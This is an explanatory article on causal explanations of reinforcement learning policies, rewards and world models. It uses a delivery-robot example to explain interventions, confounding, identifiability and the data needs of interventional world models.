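# Causal Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Policies and Rewards

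## What is a causal explanation of a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Such agents have beaten top Go players and controlled the plasma in experimental fusion reactors. Most of them use neural networks, and inspecting a network's weights reveals very little about why the agent chose one action over another. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain these choices. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers for *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no consensus on how to classify them.

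Causal explanation is one approach within the field. It identifies an observation, action, reward or environment that, had it been different, would have changed the agent's behaviour or the result of that behaviour. Defining this precisely requires terms from both reinforcement learning and the theory of causation.

### States, actions and rewards

At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to its next state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The dynamics are the rule by which the current state and action produce the next state. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. It may fix one action for each observation or give each action a probability. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the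 probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The return is the total reward, sometimes discounted, that the agent collects over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. With discounting, it is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, so a γ near 0 makes the agent favor immediate rewards, while γ = 1 counts every reward in full. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The training process is the sequence of experiences and updates that produced the policy. It usually ends before anyone uses the agent, and the policy is fixed from then on.

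Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip a day. It rains on half the days, and a lamp at the depot is lit exactly when it rains. The short path to the customer takes 1 minute in dry weather and 6 in wet weather, while the long path always takes 3. The reward is minus the number of minutes the trip takes. The robot observes only the lamp, and it has learned to take the long path when the lamp is lit and the short path otherwise. Each episode has one action and one reward, so the return equals the reward. The return is −1 on dry days and −3 on wet days, for an average of −2.

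### One episode as a causal graph

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms stand for everything the model leaves out, and they follow some probability distribution. The robot's day needs five equations:

- weather = rain or dry, each with probability ½ (pure noise)
- lamp = lit if it rains, unlit otherwise
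- path = long if the lamp is lit, short otherwise (the policy)
- minutes = 3 on the long path; on the short path, 1 if dry and 6 if wet (the dynamics)
- reward = −minutes (the reward function)

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. In the example, the graph is weather → lamp → path → minutes → reward, with another arrow from weather to minutes. In a longer episode, each state and action has arrows to the next state and the reward. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws such a graph with solid arrows for transitions and rewards, which come from the environment, and dotted arrows for the dependence of actions on states, which comes from the policy.

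Keeping policy, dynamics and reward separate lets us replace one equation without changing the others. Such a replacement is an intervention, which sets or shifts a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes, and is written do(X = x). For example, do(path = short) replaces the policy's equation with "path = short". Rain still falls on half the days and still slows the short path. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this a hard intervention. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without fixing it to a constant. Switching to a different policy is a soft intervention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) writes it as do(π), meaning that the rule π replaces whatever used to choose the action. With one lamp and two paths, there are only four deterministic rules to try.

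| Policy put in place | Return when dry | Return when wet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long if lit, short if unlit (the learned policy) | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Always long | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Always short | −1 | −6 | −3.5 |
| Short if lit, long if unlit | −3 | −6 | −4.5 |

The robot's variables are obvious, but for a real agent someone has to choose them, and the explanation can't include anything outside the chosen variables. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game built for research, one game state is a 16 × 16 grid with 27 features per cell, or almost 7,000 numbers. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) builds causal graphs of play in this game after reducing the grid to counts of each type of unit, using features that experts nominated.

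### Seeing, doing and imagining

If the robot's owner forces it to take the short path every day, the average is −3.5, which is worse than the −3 from forcing the long path. But an owner who compared the paths using the robot's logbook would think the short path was two minutes better, because the days on which the robot took the short path average −1 and the days on which it took the long path average −3.

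The logbook is correct, but the robot took the short path only on dry days, so −1 is what the short path yields in dry weather. Forcing the robot to take the short path makes its choice independent of the weather, so the average includes wet days too: ½ × (−1) + ½ × (−6) = −3.5. Both figures are weighted averages of −1 and −6. The logbook figure weights them by how often each weather occurs on short-path days, which were all dry, while the forced figure weights them by how often each weather occurs overall.

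Weather is a confounder here, a factor that affects both the supposed cause (the path) and its supposed effect (the minutes, and through them the reward). It became one because the policy is good. A good policy tends to choose each action in the circumstances that suit it, so the agent's records make the action look better than it is.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a medical example of the same reversal. Physicians give treatment 1 to the youngest four-fifths of their patients and treatment 0 to the oldest fifth. On an age scale from 0 to 1, patients recover if they are below 0.4, but treatment 1 lowers that limit, say to 0.3. In the records, 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover and nobody on treatment 0 does. Yet 40% would recover if everyone received treatment 0, compared with 30% if everyone received treatment 1.

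Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest level, association, concerns what seeing X reveals about Y, written P(y | x). The logbook's −1 belongs to this level. The middle level, intervention, concerns what happens to Y if somebody sets X, written P(y | do(x)), and −3.5 belongs here. The highest level, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular past case had something been different. No amount of information from a lower level can by itself answer a question from a higher one. The next section covers identification, the problem of determining when extra assumptions make an answer possible.

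Last Tuesday it rained, and the robot took the long path and needed 3 minutes. A counterfactual question is what its return would have been that day on the short path. The answer is −6, which differs from both earlier figures. To compute it, we infer Tuesday's noise (rain) from the record, replace the path equation with "path = short", and recompute the rest with the same noise. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional questions, which are typically about the future effects of an action, from counterfactual questions, which are about events that have already occurred.

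Experiments do not settle counterfactuals in general. As Pearl notes, nobody can go back and withhold a drug from patients who have already received it. This obstacle is often smaller with software agents. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) uses a simulator in which all randomness in the agent and environment comes from one random seed. An analyst can rewind an episode, change one thing, and run it again with the same seed, which is not possible with a robot on a real street.

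Déletang and colleagues also show how little one may learn from only watching an agent. They placed two trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. The floor was either grass or sand, and its type always matched the side the pill was on. Agent A had trained only on such matched mazes, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill. In the matched mazes they behaved the same way, each going left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then placed the pill at random, regardless of the floor. When they put it on the left, agent B still went left with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability 0.536, close to chance, because it had been following the floor.

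The robot's lamp and the rain are just as perfectly correlated. Nobody could tell from the logbook alone whether the robot responds to the lamp or to wet ground. To find out, someone would have to see what the robot does when the lamp is lit on a dry day. It would take the long path, and the return would be −3.

The timing of an intervention also matters. Suppose the city resurfaces the short path, so that it takes only 2 minutes in rain. The robot's policy is fixed, so it still takes the long path whenever the lamp is lit, and its average stays at −2. If it is retrained on the new surface, it will learn to take the short path every day, for an average of −1.5. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes post-policy interventions, which come too late for the policy to adapt, from pre-policy interventions, which come early enough. It argues that a learned policy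 is in general not an agent, since it would not adapt if its actions began to have different effects. The training process would adapt, so the paper counts that as the agent. Whether or not one uses "agent" this way, a change to the dynamics or the reward function alters a fixed policy's rule only if someone retrains it.

### What needs explaining, and compared with what

"Why did the robot do that?" can be a question about one action, such as taking the long path this morning, or about the whole policy, which is how the robot chooses paths in general. Someone else may want to explain a past outcome, such as Tuesday's 3 minutes, or a reward, by asking what the score of −3 depends on and whether a late but undamaged parcel would have scored the same. These explanations use different equations. Explaining this morning's action requires only the lamp and the policy. Explaining Tuesday's 3 minutes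 also requires the dynamics, and explaining the score requires the reward function.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, divide the field a little differently, into behaviour, outcomes and predictions, where a prediction is an estimate of an outcome such as the future return. They criticise earlier work, which used Shapley values to divide credit among the features an agent observes, for often leaving unclear which of these it was explaining. A feature can be important to one and irrelevant to another. For example, a robot that always took the short path would ignore the lamp when choosing its path, but anyone predicting its return would need to know whether the lamp was lit, since the return is −1 when it is unlit and −6 when it is lit.

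An explanation also needs an alternative to compare the event with. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. People also expect one or two selected causes rather than the complete list, and statistics do not satisfy them without an underlying cause.

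Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, formalizes this using structural causal models. P is the fact and Q is the foil. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller says a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. If an image classifier labels a bird a crow and the user asks why it didn't label it a magpie, pointing to the beak is useless, because magpies have beaks too.

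The explanation depends on the foil. The lit lamp explains why the robot took the long path rather than the short one, but not why it took the long path rather than staying at the depot, since it has no action for staying. Miller separates these "rather than" questions from "but" questions, such as "why the long path today but the short one yesterday?", which compare two things that happened. A "rather than" question needs a model or an experiment to supply the missing alternative. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents one attempt to supply it, the action influence model, which is a causal graph in which each edge belongs to an action.

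One reason people want such explanations is to repair agents that fail. Failures that look alike can have different causes, each needing a different repair. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned benchmark for this problem but has no results yet. One of its environments is a 6 × 6 grid with large treasures worth 10 and small ones worth 1. An agent there may settle for small treasures because somebody set the large reward to 1.5, or because reward clipping, a common training technique, made the two rewards equal. The discount factor may also be 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes a large treasure three steps farther away than a small one worth only 0.27 times as much.

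Others want to predict what an agent will do before they release it. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnár and Towers, 2025) proposes testing explanations by whether a person can pick the agent's next action or goal from a list. Explanations also matter for oversight. Beechey and colleagues ask whether human operators should entrust a fusion reactor to an agent whose decisions they cannot understand, and regulators want somebody to be accountable for systems that affect the public.

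These purposes do not all have the same requirements. A correlation can be enough for prediction, at least for a while. A person who thinks the robot reacts to the rain itself will predict its path correctly every day until the lamp's bulb burns out. On the next wet day, the robot will take the short path and need 6 minutes, and that person will look for the fault in the wrong place.

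## What does an interventional world model learn, and what data does it need?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will develop. An agent can plan with one by comparing the predicted results of several actions before taking any of them, and an analyst can use one to work out what would happen if the agent acted differently. Both need to know what follows when someone imposes an action. A model that predicts this is an interventional world model, and its target is

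P(next state | history, do(action)),

where the history contains all observations and actions so far. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, calls this the interventional outcome kernel. It assigns a probability distribution over outcomes to every pair of history and action. On a rainy day, the delivery robot's kernel gives 6 minutes for the short path and 3 for the long one, regardless of which path the robot's policy would choose. The kernel describes only the dynamics, so it stays the same when somebody replaces the policy.

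Many models called "world models" have a different target. Some estimate P(next state | history) without the action as an input, so they average over whatever the agent usually does. Yu proves that the unavoidable loss from leaving out the action equals the information the action carries about the outcome. Suppose a coin toss decides the robot's path, and a predictor is given the weather but not the result of the toss. On a wet day, its best prediction gives 3 minutes and 6 minutes a probability of one half each. Its loss is then exactly one bit higher than that of a model that takes the path as an input.

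Some robot controllers, known as world-action models, predict a future from the history and then infer the action that goes with it. Yu shows that perfect training on demonstrations gives such a controller the same action probabilities as one that copies the demonstrator directly, because averaging P(action | history, future) over the predicted futures gives P(action | history). The controller predicts the future but never compares one action with another. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) lists the related evaluation mistake of treating a model's skill at continuing a passive recording as evidence that it can predict interventions.

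Other models do take the action as an input and learn P(next state | history, action) from logs. This still isn't the kernel, because it describes the occasions on which the agent happened to take the action. To see when the two agree, let Y(a) be the outcome that action a would produce. Then

P(Y(a) = y | h) = P(Y(a) = y | h, A = a) = P(Y = y | h, A = a).

The left-hand side is the kernel, and the right-hand side is what a model can learn from logs. The first equality requires that, among occasions with the same history, the agent's choice carries no further information about what action a would produce. The second requires only that the recorded outcome of a is the outcome a produces. The right-hand side is defined only if the agent took action a with positive probability after history h.

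An interventional world model needs a log that contains everything the controller acted on and has coverage, meaning that the agent tried every action of interest in every relevant situation. If either condition fails, the learned transition is "only a predictive conditional" (Kori and Russo, 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*).

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that simulators and many tabletop robots can meet the recording requirement. An analyst who runs a software agent can save every input to its policy. For models trained on videos of people, nobody recorded the actions, so another model has to infer them from the images, and the video doesn't contain everything the person knew. Yu and colleagues argue that the kernel then generally can't be recovered, even if researchers can reset the environment,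 because errors in the inferred actions become part of every prediction.

### When nobody has tried the action

The robot in the previous section always takes the long path in rain. Suppose its logbook records the weather, the lamp, the path and the minutes taken. These records are on-policy data, meaning they come from episodes in which the agent followed its own policy, so they include no case of the robot taking the short path in rain.

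Let x be the missing return. Forcing the short path every day would give an average of ½ × (−1) + ½ × x, which is −3.5 if x is −6 and −2.5 if x is −4. Forcing the long path gives −3, so forcing the short path is better exactly when x is above −5. Another thousand days of logs would not reveal x, since each day would add either a dry trip on the short path or a wet trip on the long one. A neural network trained on the logs would still output a time for the short path in rain, and it might well be 1 minute, because every trip on the short path in its data took 1 minute.

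Yu's non-identification theorem shows the same thing with a smaller example. A quantity is identified if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Suppose an agent always chooses action 0 and always gets outcome 0. In one environment action 1 would also give 0, and in another it would give 1. The logs from the two environments are identical, so no one can determine from them which environment produced them.

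Yu also calculates how much reward a learner can lose through this ignorance. Suppose action 0 always yields a reward of ½, while action 1 yields 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and the logs contain only action 0. A learner that chooses action 1 with probability p falls short of the best achievable reward by (1 − p)/2 in the first environment and p/2 in the second. The larger of these is at least ¼ for any p. A learner that imitates the logs never tries action 1 and can lose ½. Trying action 1 once reveals which environment it is, and the loss drops to zero. These results assume unlimited data and perfect training, and Yu ran no experiments. Assuming unlimited data makes the negative result stronger, since a real learner has less data.

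### When the log leaves out a cause

Now suppose the robot errs at random on 10% of days and takes the path that its policy would normally reject. Coverage is no longer a problem, because the robot sometimes takes the short path in rain. In 100 typical days its trips look like this:

| | Dry (50 days) | Wet (50 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Short path | 45 days, return −1 | 5 days, return −6 |
| Long path | 5 days, return −3 | 45 days, return −3 |

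Suppose the logbook lists only the path and the minutes, with no record of the rain or the lamp. The 50 short-path days have an average return of (45 × (−1) + 5 × (−6)) / 50 = −1.5, and the long-path days average −3. A model that learns from this logbook will predict −1.5 for the short path and recommend it, but forcing the short path every day gives an average of −3.5. More data would only make the estimate of −1.5 more precise.

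If the logbook also records whether it rained, the same 100 days give the right answer. The short path averages −1 on dry days and −6 on wet days. It rains on half of all days, so weighting the two averages equally gives −3.5, as before. Recording the lamp instead would work just as well, because the weather affects the robot's choice only through the lamp.

Yu's theorem covers this failure too. For example, a demonstrator sees a coin toss that the log omits, and chooses action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In the first environment, the outcome equals the action. In the second, it is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, whatever the action. In both environments, the log shows action 1 with outcome 1 half the time and action 0 with outcome 0 the other half. But forcing action 1 produces outcome 1 every time in the first environment and half the time in the second.

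An analyst can create a hidden confounder by simplifying the data. For example, an analyst might reduce each game screen to a few counts before fitting a model. If the policy responds to a detail on the screen that the counts leave out, and that detail also affects the next state, it becomes a hidden confounder even though the full log recorded it.

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) puts a lower bound on the error that hidden confounding causes. Under an intervention, a prediction's mean squared error is the unavoidable noise plus the squared distance between the prediction and the true interventional mean. When somebody forces the short path every day, returns of −1 and −6 are equally common, so even the correct prediction of −3.5 has a mean squared error of 6.25. Predicting −1.5 raises the error to 10.25, and the extra 4 is the square of the 2-minute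 bias.

In a linear-Gaussian model, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus Gaussian noise. In one dimension, suppose a hidden cause affects the next state with strength k, and observing the action rather than forcing it shifts the hidden cause's expected value by m. A model that fits the observed data perfectly then predicts an expected next state that is off by km under intervention, so its mean squared error is at least k²m².

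Song and Cai tested this in a simulation by raising the strength of the confounding from 0 to 1. The mean squared error of a model fitted to observed sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a model given the true causal graph stayed at about 0.040. The gap also grew from 1.259 to 4.764 as they lengthened the prediction period. These figures measure how much error results from lacking causal information. They don't show that a model could have recovered that information from the confounded records, because Song and Cai supplied the graph.

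### How varied do the actions have to be?

Positive probability is a weak requirement. When the robot errs on 10% of days, it takes the short path in rain about once every 20 days. If it erred on 1% of days, that would happen about once every 200 days, and a year of logs would include only one or two such trips to estimate from.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for continuous states and actions. The model receives an observation, such as an image, that is an unknown but invertible function of the state z, and has to learn both the state and the dynamics. The true dynamics are linear, with next state = Az + Ba + noise, where a is the action and A and B are fixed matrices. All the variables are Gaussian.

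They prove that a perfectly trained model recovers the state and the average effect of every action, up to a rotation or reflection of the coordinates, under two conditions. First, the covariance matrix of the predictable part of the next state must have a smallest eigenvalue greater than the square of its largest. This makes every true coordinate of the state easier to predict than any nonlinear distortion of it, so training favours the true coordinates. Second, actions taken in the same state must vary in every direction, which is the continuous version of coverage.

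The variation in actions matters because if the agent always acts by a fixed rule a = Kz, the next state is (A + BK)z plus noise, and the data determine only the sum A + BK. In one dimension with K = 1, a model with A = 0.2 and B = 0.6 fits the data as well as one with A = 0.8 and B = 0, in which the action has no effect.

Adding random noise to the actions breaks this tie, and in theory any amount is enough. But if the noise is small, a wrong model can fit the data almost as well as a correct one. For noise with standard deviation σ, Zhang and colleagues show that a model with an excess error of δ on the agent's own actions can have an excess error of δ/σ² on actions with the same average but a standard deviation of 1. When σ = 0.1, that is a hundred times larger. They prove this by constructing such a model, but ordinary training won't necessarily produce one that bad.

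Their experiments show the same trend. They used two-dimensional states and actions, four ways of distorting the observations, and 100,000 recorded transitions per run. They varied σ from 0 to 1 while keeping the overall spread of the actions constant. At σ = 0, the models were accurate on the policy's own actions but made large errors on actions with twice the usual spread, and they could not separate the effect of the state from the effect of the action. Both problems shrank as σ increased. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models in a planner, which chose among 210 six-step action sequences for each of 180 goals. The planner ended far from its goals when the training actions had varied little, and its error almost disappeared when they had varied a lot.

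Predictive models are usually tested on new data from the same source, which for a world model means more episodes under the same policy. The σ = 0 models would have passed this test. Yu recommends starting from one state, imposing several different actions, and comparing each prediction with what happens. This is easy in a simulator that can rewind, but slow and sometimes dangerous on a real robot.

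### Does the model need a causal graph?

Everything so far applies to any model that predicts from a history and an action. A causal dynamics model also contains a graph showing which current variables and actions each next-state variable depends on. The graph is sparse if each variable depends on only a few others.

A sparse model can handle combinations of values it has never seen. Suppose a state has ten yes-or-no variables. If a model lets the next value of one variable depend on all ten, it has 1,024 cases to learn. If the variable depends on only two of them, a sparse model has four cases to learn, and unusual values of the other eight don't affect its prediction. Kori and Russo credit research on causal dynamics with improving generalisation and producing compact state descriptions that other tasks can reuse.

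One way to find the graph is to use statistical tests of conditional independence, as *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) does. For each pair of variables, the test checks whether the earlier value of one still helps to predict the later value of the other once the rest of the relevant history is known. The strength of the evidence for each link determines how much weight the model gives that input. The test has to look back far enough. In an experiment where a door opened three steps after an agent pressed its switch, the method found none of the true mechanism with a shorter history, and about 60% of it with a history of three steps or more.

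The method in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns a probability for every possible edge. It samples graphs from these probabilities during training, so that gradient descent can adjust them along with the rest of the model. The agent also sets variables to chosen values. If setting one variable makes another's next value more probable than the model would otherwise predict, training raises the probability of the edge between them. If the value becomes less probable, training lowers the edge's probability. The method keeps separate graphs for different kinds of state because an edge may hold only in some of them. For example, pushing a door opens it only when it is unlocked.

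Song and Cai add an edge between two parts of a system when an intervention on one produces a detectable response in the other. The number of trials needed per edge grows only with the logarithm of the number of edges. With 20 true edges, if half the attempted interventions succeed and 80% of the responses are detectable, 15 trials per edge are enough to find all 20 with 95% probability. But their rule accepts an edge after a single detected response, and the guarantee covers only missing edges, not false ones.

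All of these methods need varied data. The robot's lamp is lit exactly when it rains, so once the path and either the lamp or the weather are known, the other adds nothing to a prediction of the minutes. An independence test could therefore discard the wrong one. The robot's random errors don't help, because they vary only the path. Someone would again have to light the lamp on a dry day to separate its effect from the weather's.

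Zhao and colleagues compared several models in Chemical, a simulated environment where a graph determines which variables affect one another. They tested each model on states unlike its training data, with noise in some variables. Causal dynamics learning (CDL) is an earlier method that learns a single sparse graph. The two dense models, a plain neural network and a graph neural network, are not restricted to a sparse graph. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for two graph shapes.

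| Model | Fork, 2 noisy variables | Fork, 6 noisy | Chain, 2 noisy | Chain, 6 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 36.3 | 21.6 | 29.2 | 20.5 |
| Plain neural network | 31.1 | 32.4 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| CDL | 35.6 | 42.2 | 34.9 | 42.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 63.2 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 49.7 |

With two noisy variables in the fork, CDL is no better than the graph neural network, but with six it is about 20 points ahead, as one would expect if sparsity helps a model ignore irrelevant variables. Zhao and colleagues' own method scores higher still, but its results vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points in its best case.

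However, a large predictive model may not need a graph if its training data contain enough varied actions. The most direct evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who trained 1,240 models on three simulated tasks in which several agents must coordinate, such as passing one another in a narrow corridor. To vary the data, they replaced a share of the expert agents' actions with random ones. As this share rose, the recovered graphs became more accurate, and so did the models' predictions when the agents switched to very different policies. On one task, the prediction error fell by up to a factor of 100.

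Models with better graphs also made better predictions, but this relationship vanished when Ghosh and colleagues compared models trained with the same share of random actions. The random actions were a confounder because they had improved both the graphs and the predictions. When the models could observe the whole state, a model with no graph did as well as one with a graph trained on the same data. Collecting more demonstrations without making them more random made little difference.

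The graph did help when the agents saw only part of the state, or when the researchers changed the layout of the environment. An incorrect graph was worse than none. These results fit with Zhao and colleagues' results, since they too tested their models on unfamiliar states. Varied actions seem to prepare a model for new policies, while a correct sparse graph helps more with new situations. It is unclear whether this holds for large models, because Ghosh and colleagues used small simulations of two to four agents, and a model trained on far more varied data might encounter fewer unfamiliar situations.

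Varied actions also have drawbacks. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that if each of n agents acts randomly a fraction f of the time, the number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/fⁿ. At f = 0.1, that is a factor of 10 for one agent and 1,000 for three. They advise against random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

A correct graph also doesn't guarantee that an agent will act well. Song and Cai tested language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of 134 text-based household tasks. Agents with no world model completed 41.79% of the tasks, while agents with a world model fitted to observed sequences completed 37.31%. Agents that received the true causal graph completed 42.54%, one task more than those with no world model. Song and Cai's full method, which also uses the graph to check each proposed action before the agent takes it, reached 49.55%. In a separate test on customer-service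 tasks, highlighting the current goal in the prompt raised the success rate of agents that had the true graph from 45% to 75%, with no change to the graph.

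## Why is a model of the environment not an explanation of the policy or the reward?

Suppose the delivery robot's owner has a perfect interventional world model of the two paths, which gives the correct travel time for either path in any weather. The owner still can't tell from it whether the robot responds to the lamp or to the rain, or whether its reward depends on anything besides travel time. The model covers only the dynamics, one part of the robot's structural causal model. The policy and the reward function have their own equations, so each has to be tested separately.

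### Three questions about one robot

"What happens if the robot takes the short path in rain?" is a question about the dynamics. Someone can answer it by forcing the robot onto the short path on a wet day and timing the trip, or by using a model trained on such trips. The answer is 6 minutes, whatever the robot's policy is.

Whether the robot acts on the lamp or on the rain is a question about the policy. In the earlier test, the robot picked the long path when the lamp was lit on a dry day, so it acts on the lamp. The test ends once the robot picks a path, so the tester doesn't need to know how long either path takes. A tester with a copy of the policy doesn't even need the street, because the copy returns an action for any observation.

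Whether the robot minimises time or avoids mud is a question about the reward. Suppose rain makes the short path muddy, so that on wet days the long path is both faster and cleaner. Training then produces the same policy whether or not the reward includes a penalty for mud. To tell the two rewards apart, someone has to make the muddy path the faster one, because timing the paths and lighting the lamp won't distinguish them.

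Suppose the city resurfaces the short path again, so that it takes 2 minutes in rain but stays muddy. A robot that retrains to save time will switch to the short path, since the long one takes 3 minutes. A robot that retrains with a large penalty for mud will stay on the long path. A robot that doesn't retrain will also stay on the long path, whichever reward it had, because its policy depends only on the lamp. A robot that plans its route with a world model could switch without retraining, once someone updated the travel time in the model.

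This test has limits even when somebody retrains the robot. If a muddy trip costs an extra m, the resurfaced path scores −2 − m in rain and the long path scores −3, so the robot switches when m is below 1. Switching therefore rules out a mud penalty above 1 but not a smaller one. If the robot stays on the long path, the penalty may be large, or the robot may never have tried the resurfaced path in rain during retraining.

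| | Dynamics | Policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How long does the short path take in rain? | Does the robot act on the lamp or the rain? | Does it minimise time or avoid mud? |
| What the tester changes | The path, by force | The lamp, on a dry day | The time the wet short path takes, before retraining |
| What the tester records | Minutes | The path chosen | The path chosen after retraining |
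| What the tester needs | The street, or a model of it | The policy | The training process, or an agent that replans |
| Does retraining change the answer? | No | Possibly | Not if the reward function stays the same |

An analyst can read a hand-written reward function instead of running the experiment. The function shows what training rewarded, though many other rewards would have led to the same behaviour.

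### Different aims and different lifetimes

A world model gets better as it predicts more, whereas an explanation usually concerns one target and should be short. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reduces whole episodes of states, actions and rewards to two variables: the total reward, and a single learned cause that accounts for how the total changes when someone disturbs the agent's actions. This summary would be useless for predicting the next state, but it can still explain why a policy succeeds or fails.

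Predicting the environment and predicting the agent can also require different information. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a hidden bit that an agent can observe only through noisy readings. One action resets the bit at random, and the other holds it fixed. A model that predicts the readings after any sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because the agent could hold the bit for arbitrarily long and each further reading changes the probability that the bit is 1. But the agent in the example never holds more than twice in a row and has only three memory states, so three states are enough to predict what it will do.

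Retraining can make an explanation of the old policy obsolete, but it doesn't change the environment's dynamics. A dynamics model should therefore stay accurate in principle, but a learned one may not, because the new policy can lead the agent into situations that the model's training data didn't cover. *AnyGoal* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether world models still predict well when the agent pursues new goals that combine familiar states with familiar actions in unfamiliar ways. A diverse set of models had difficulty with this, even when each relevant state and action had appeared separately in training. *AnyGoal* recommends training methods that identify what each action does, so that a model's predictions don't depend on the behavior patterns of the policy that produced its data.

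### Changing a variable or changing a mechanism

Lighting the lamp sets one variable on one day, while resurfacing the path changes how travel time depends on path and weather on every later day. Resurfacing is therefore an intervention on a mechanism, the rule that connects a variable to its causes.

Kenton and colleagues put both kinds into one graph. Each ordinary variable is paired with a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. An arrow from one mechanism variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. For the robot's training process, there is an arrow from the travel-time mechanism to the policy, because the robot would learn a different policy on a resurfaced path, but there is no such arrow for the fixed policy.

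Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left. If someone changes the rule so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, these figures swap. A mouse that experiences the new rule over many trials will learn to choose left. If someone moves the cheese on a single trial without the mouse noticing, the mouse will still choose right.

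The graph can also be used to test whether an agent pursues something for its own sake or as a means to something else. The test cuts all the effects of a variable, then checks whether the agent still adapts when that variable's mechanism changes. Suppose the mouse gets cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. It then has no reason to adapt to how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese has no further effects to cut, and the mouse does adapt to where the cheese is likely to be, so it pursues the cheese for its own sake. This adaptation should also stop when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. If it doesn't, the mouse's behaviour might be changing for a reason unrelated to the consequences of its choice.

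Resurfacing the short path is a rough version of this test. It leaves the mud in place but removes most of the delay that rain causes there. If the retrained robot still avoids the path, it may be avoiding the mud itself rather than the delay.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are objectives, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The tester must be able to replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule, and the agents must respond optimally to every change. Real training often falls short of the optimum, and each new mechanism may require a new training run. In a comment on zac_kenton's Alignment Forum post, Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, wrote that the work's primary value is "conceptual clarification", and that whether practical algorithms exist is almost irrelevant. For explaining policies, the useful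 result is the distinction between what a policy responds to and what training was optimising. An experiment on a fixed policy can show what it responds to, but showing what training was optimising requires a change that training can respond to.

### Explaining a policy by its training data

Suppose a second robot has a lamp sensor and a ground sensor that always agreed during training, so following either one would have earned the same return. If tests show that this robot follows the lamp, someone may ask why it didn't learn to follow the ground. That question is about the training process, so neither the dynamics nor the finished policy contains the answer.

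To investigate, someone has to alter the robot's experience and retrain it, for example by breaking the lamp on some training days. If the new policy follows the ground sensor, the perfect agreement during training was part of the reason the old one followed the lamp. The earlier comparison of the two T-maze agents works the same way, because the agents differed in their training mazes.

An analyst can also look for the episodes that led to a decision. If the agent learned from a fixed collection of recorded episodes, the analyst can group similar episodes, leave out one group at a time, and train a new policy on the rest. If leaving out a group changes the action the policy chooses in some situation, the original decision depended on that group. The group may include episodes that took place far from the agent's position, because an agent's estimate of the return from one place can depend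 on its estimates for the places it can reach from there.

The result is a counterfactual about training, namely that the agent would have learned to act differently here without these episodes. It doesn't show which observation triggers the action now. The method can also miss a cause when the data are redundant. If two groups of episodes both teach the robot to take the long path in rain, removing only one changes nothing. Training is also partly random, so a single retrained policy may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the missing episodes. Repeating each run helps, but it multiplies the computation required.

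### Do capable agents already contain a world model?

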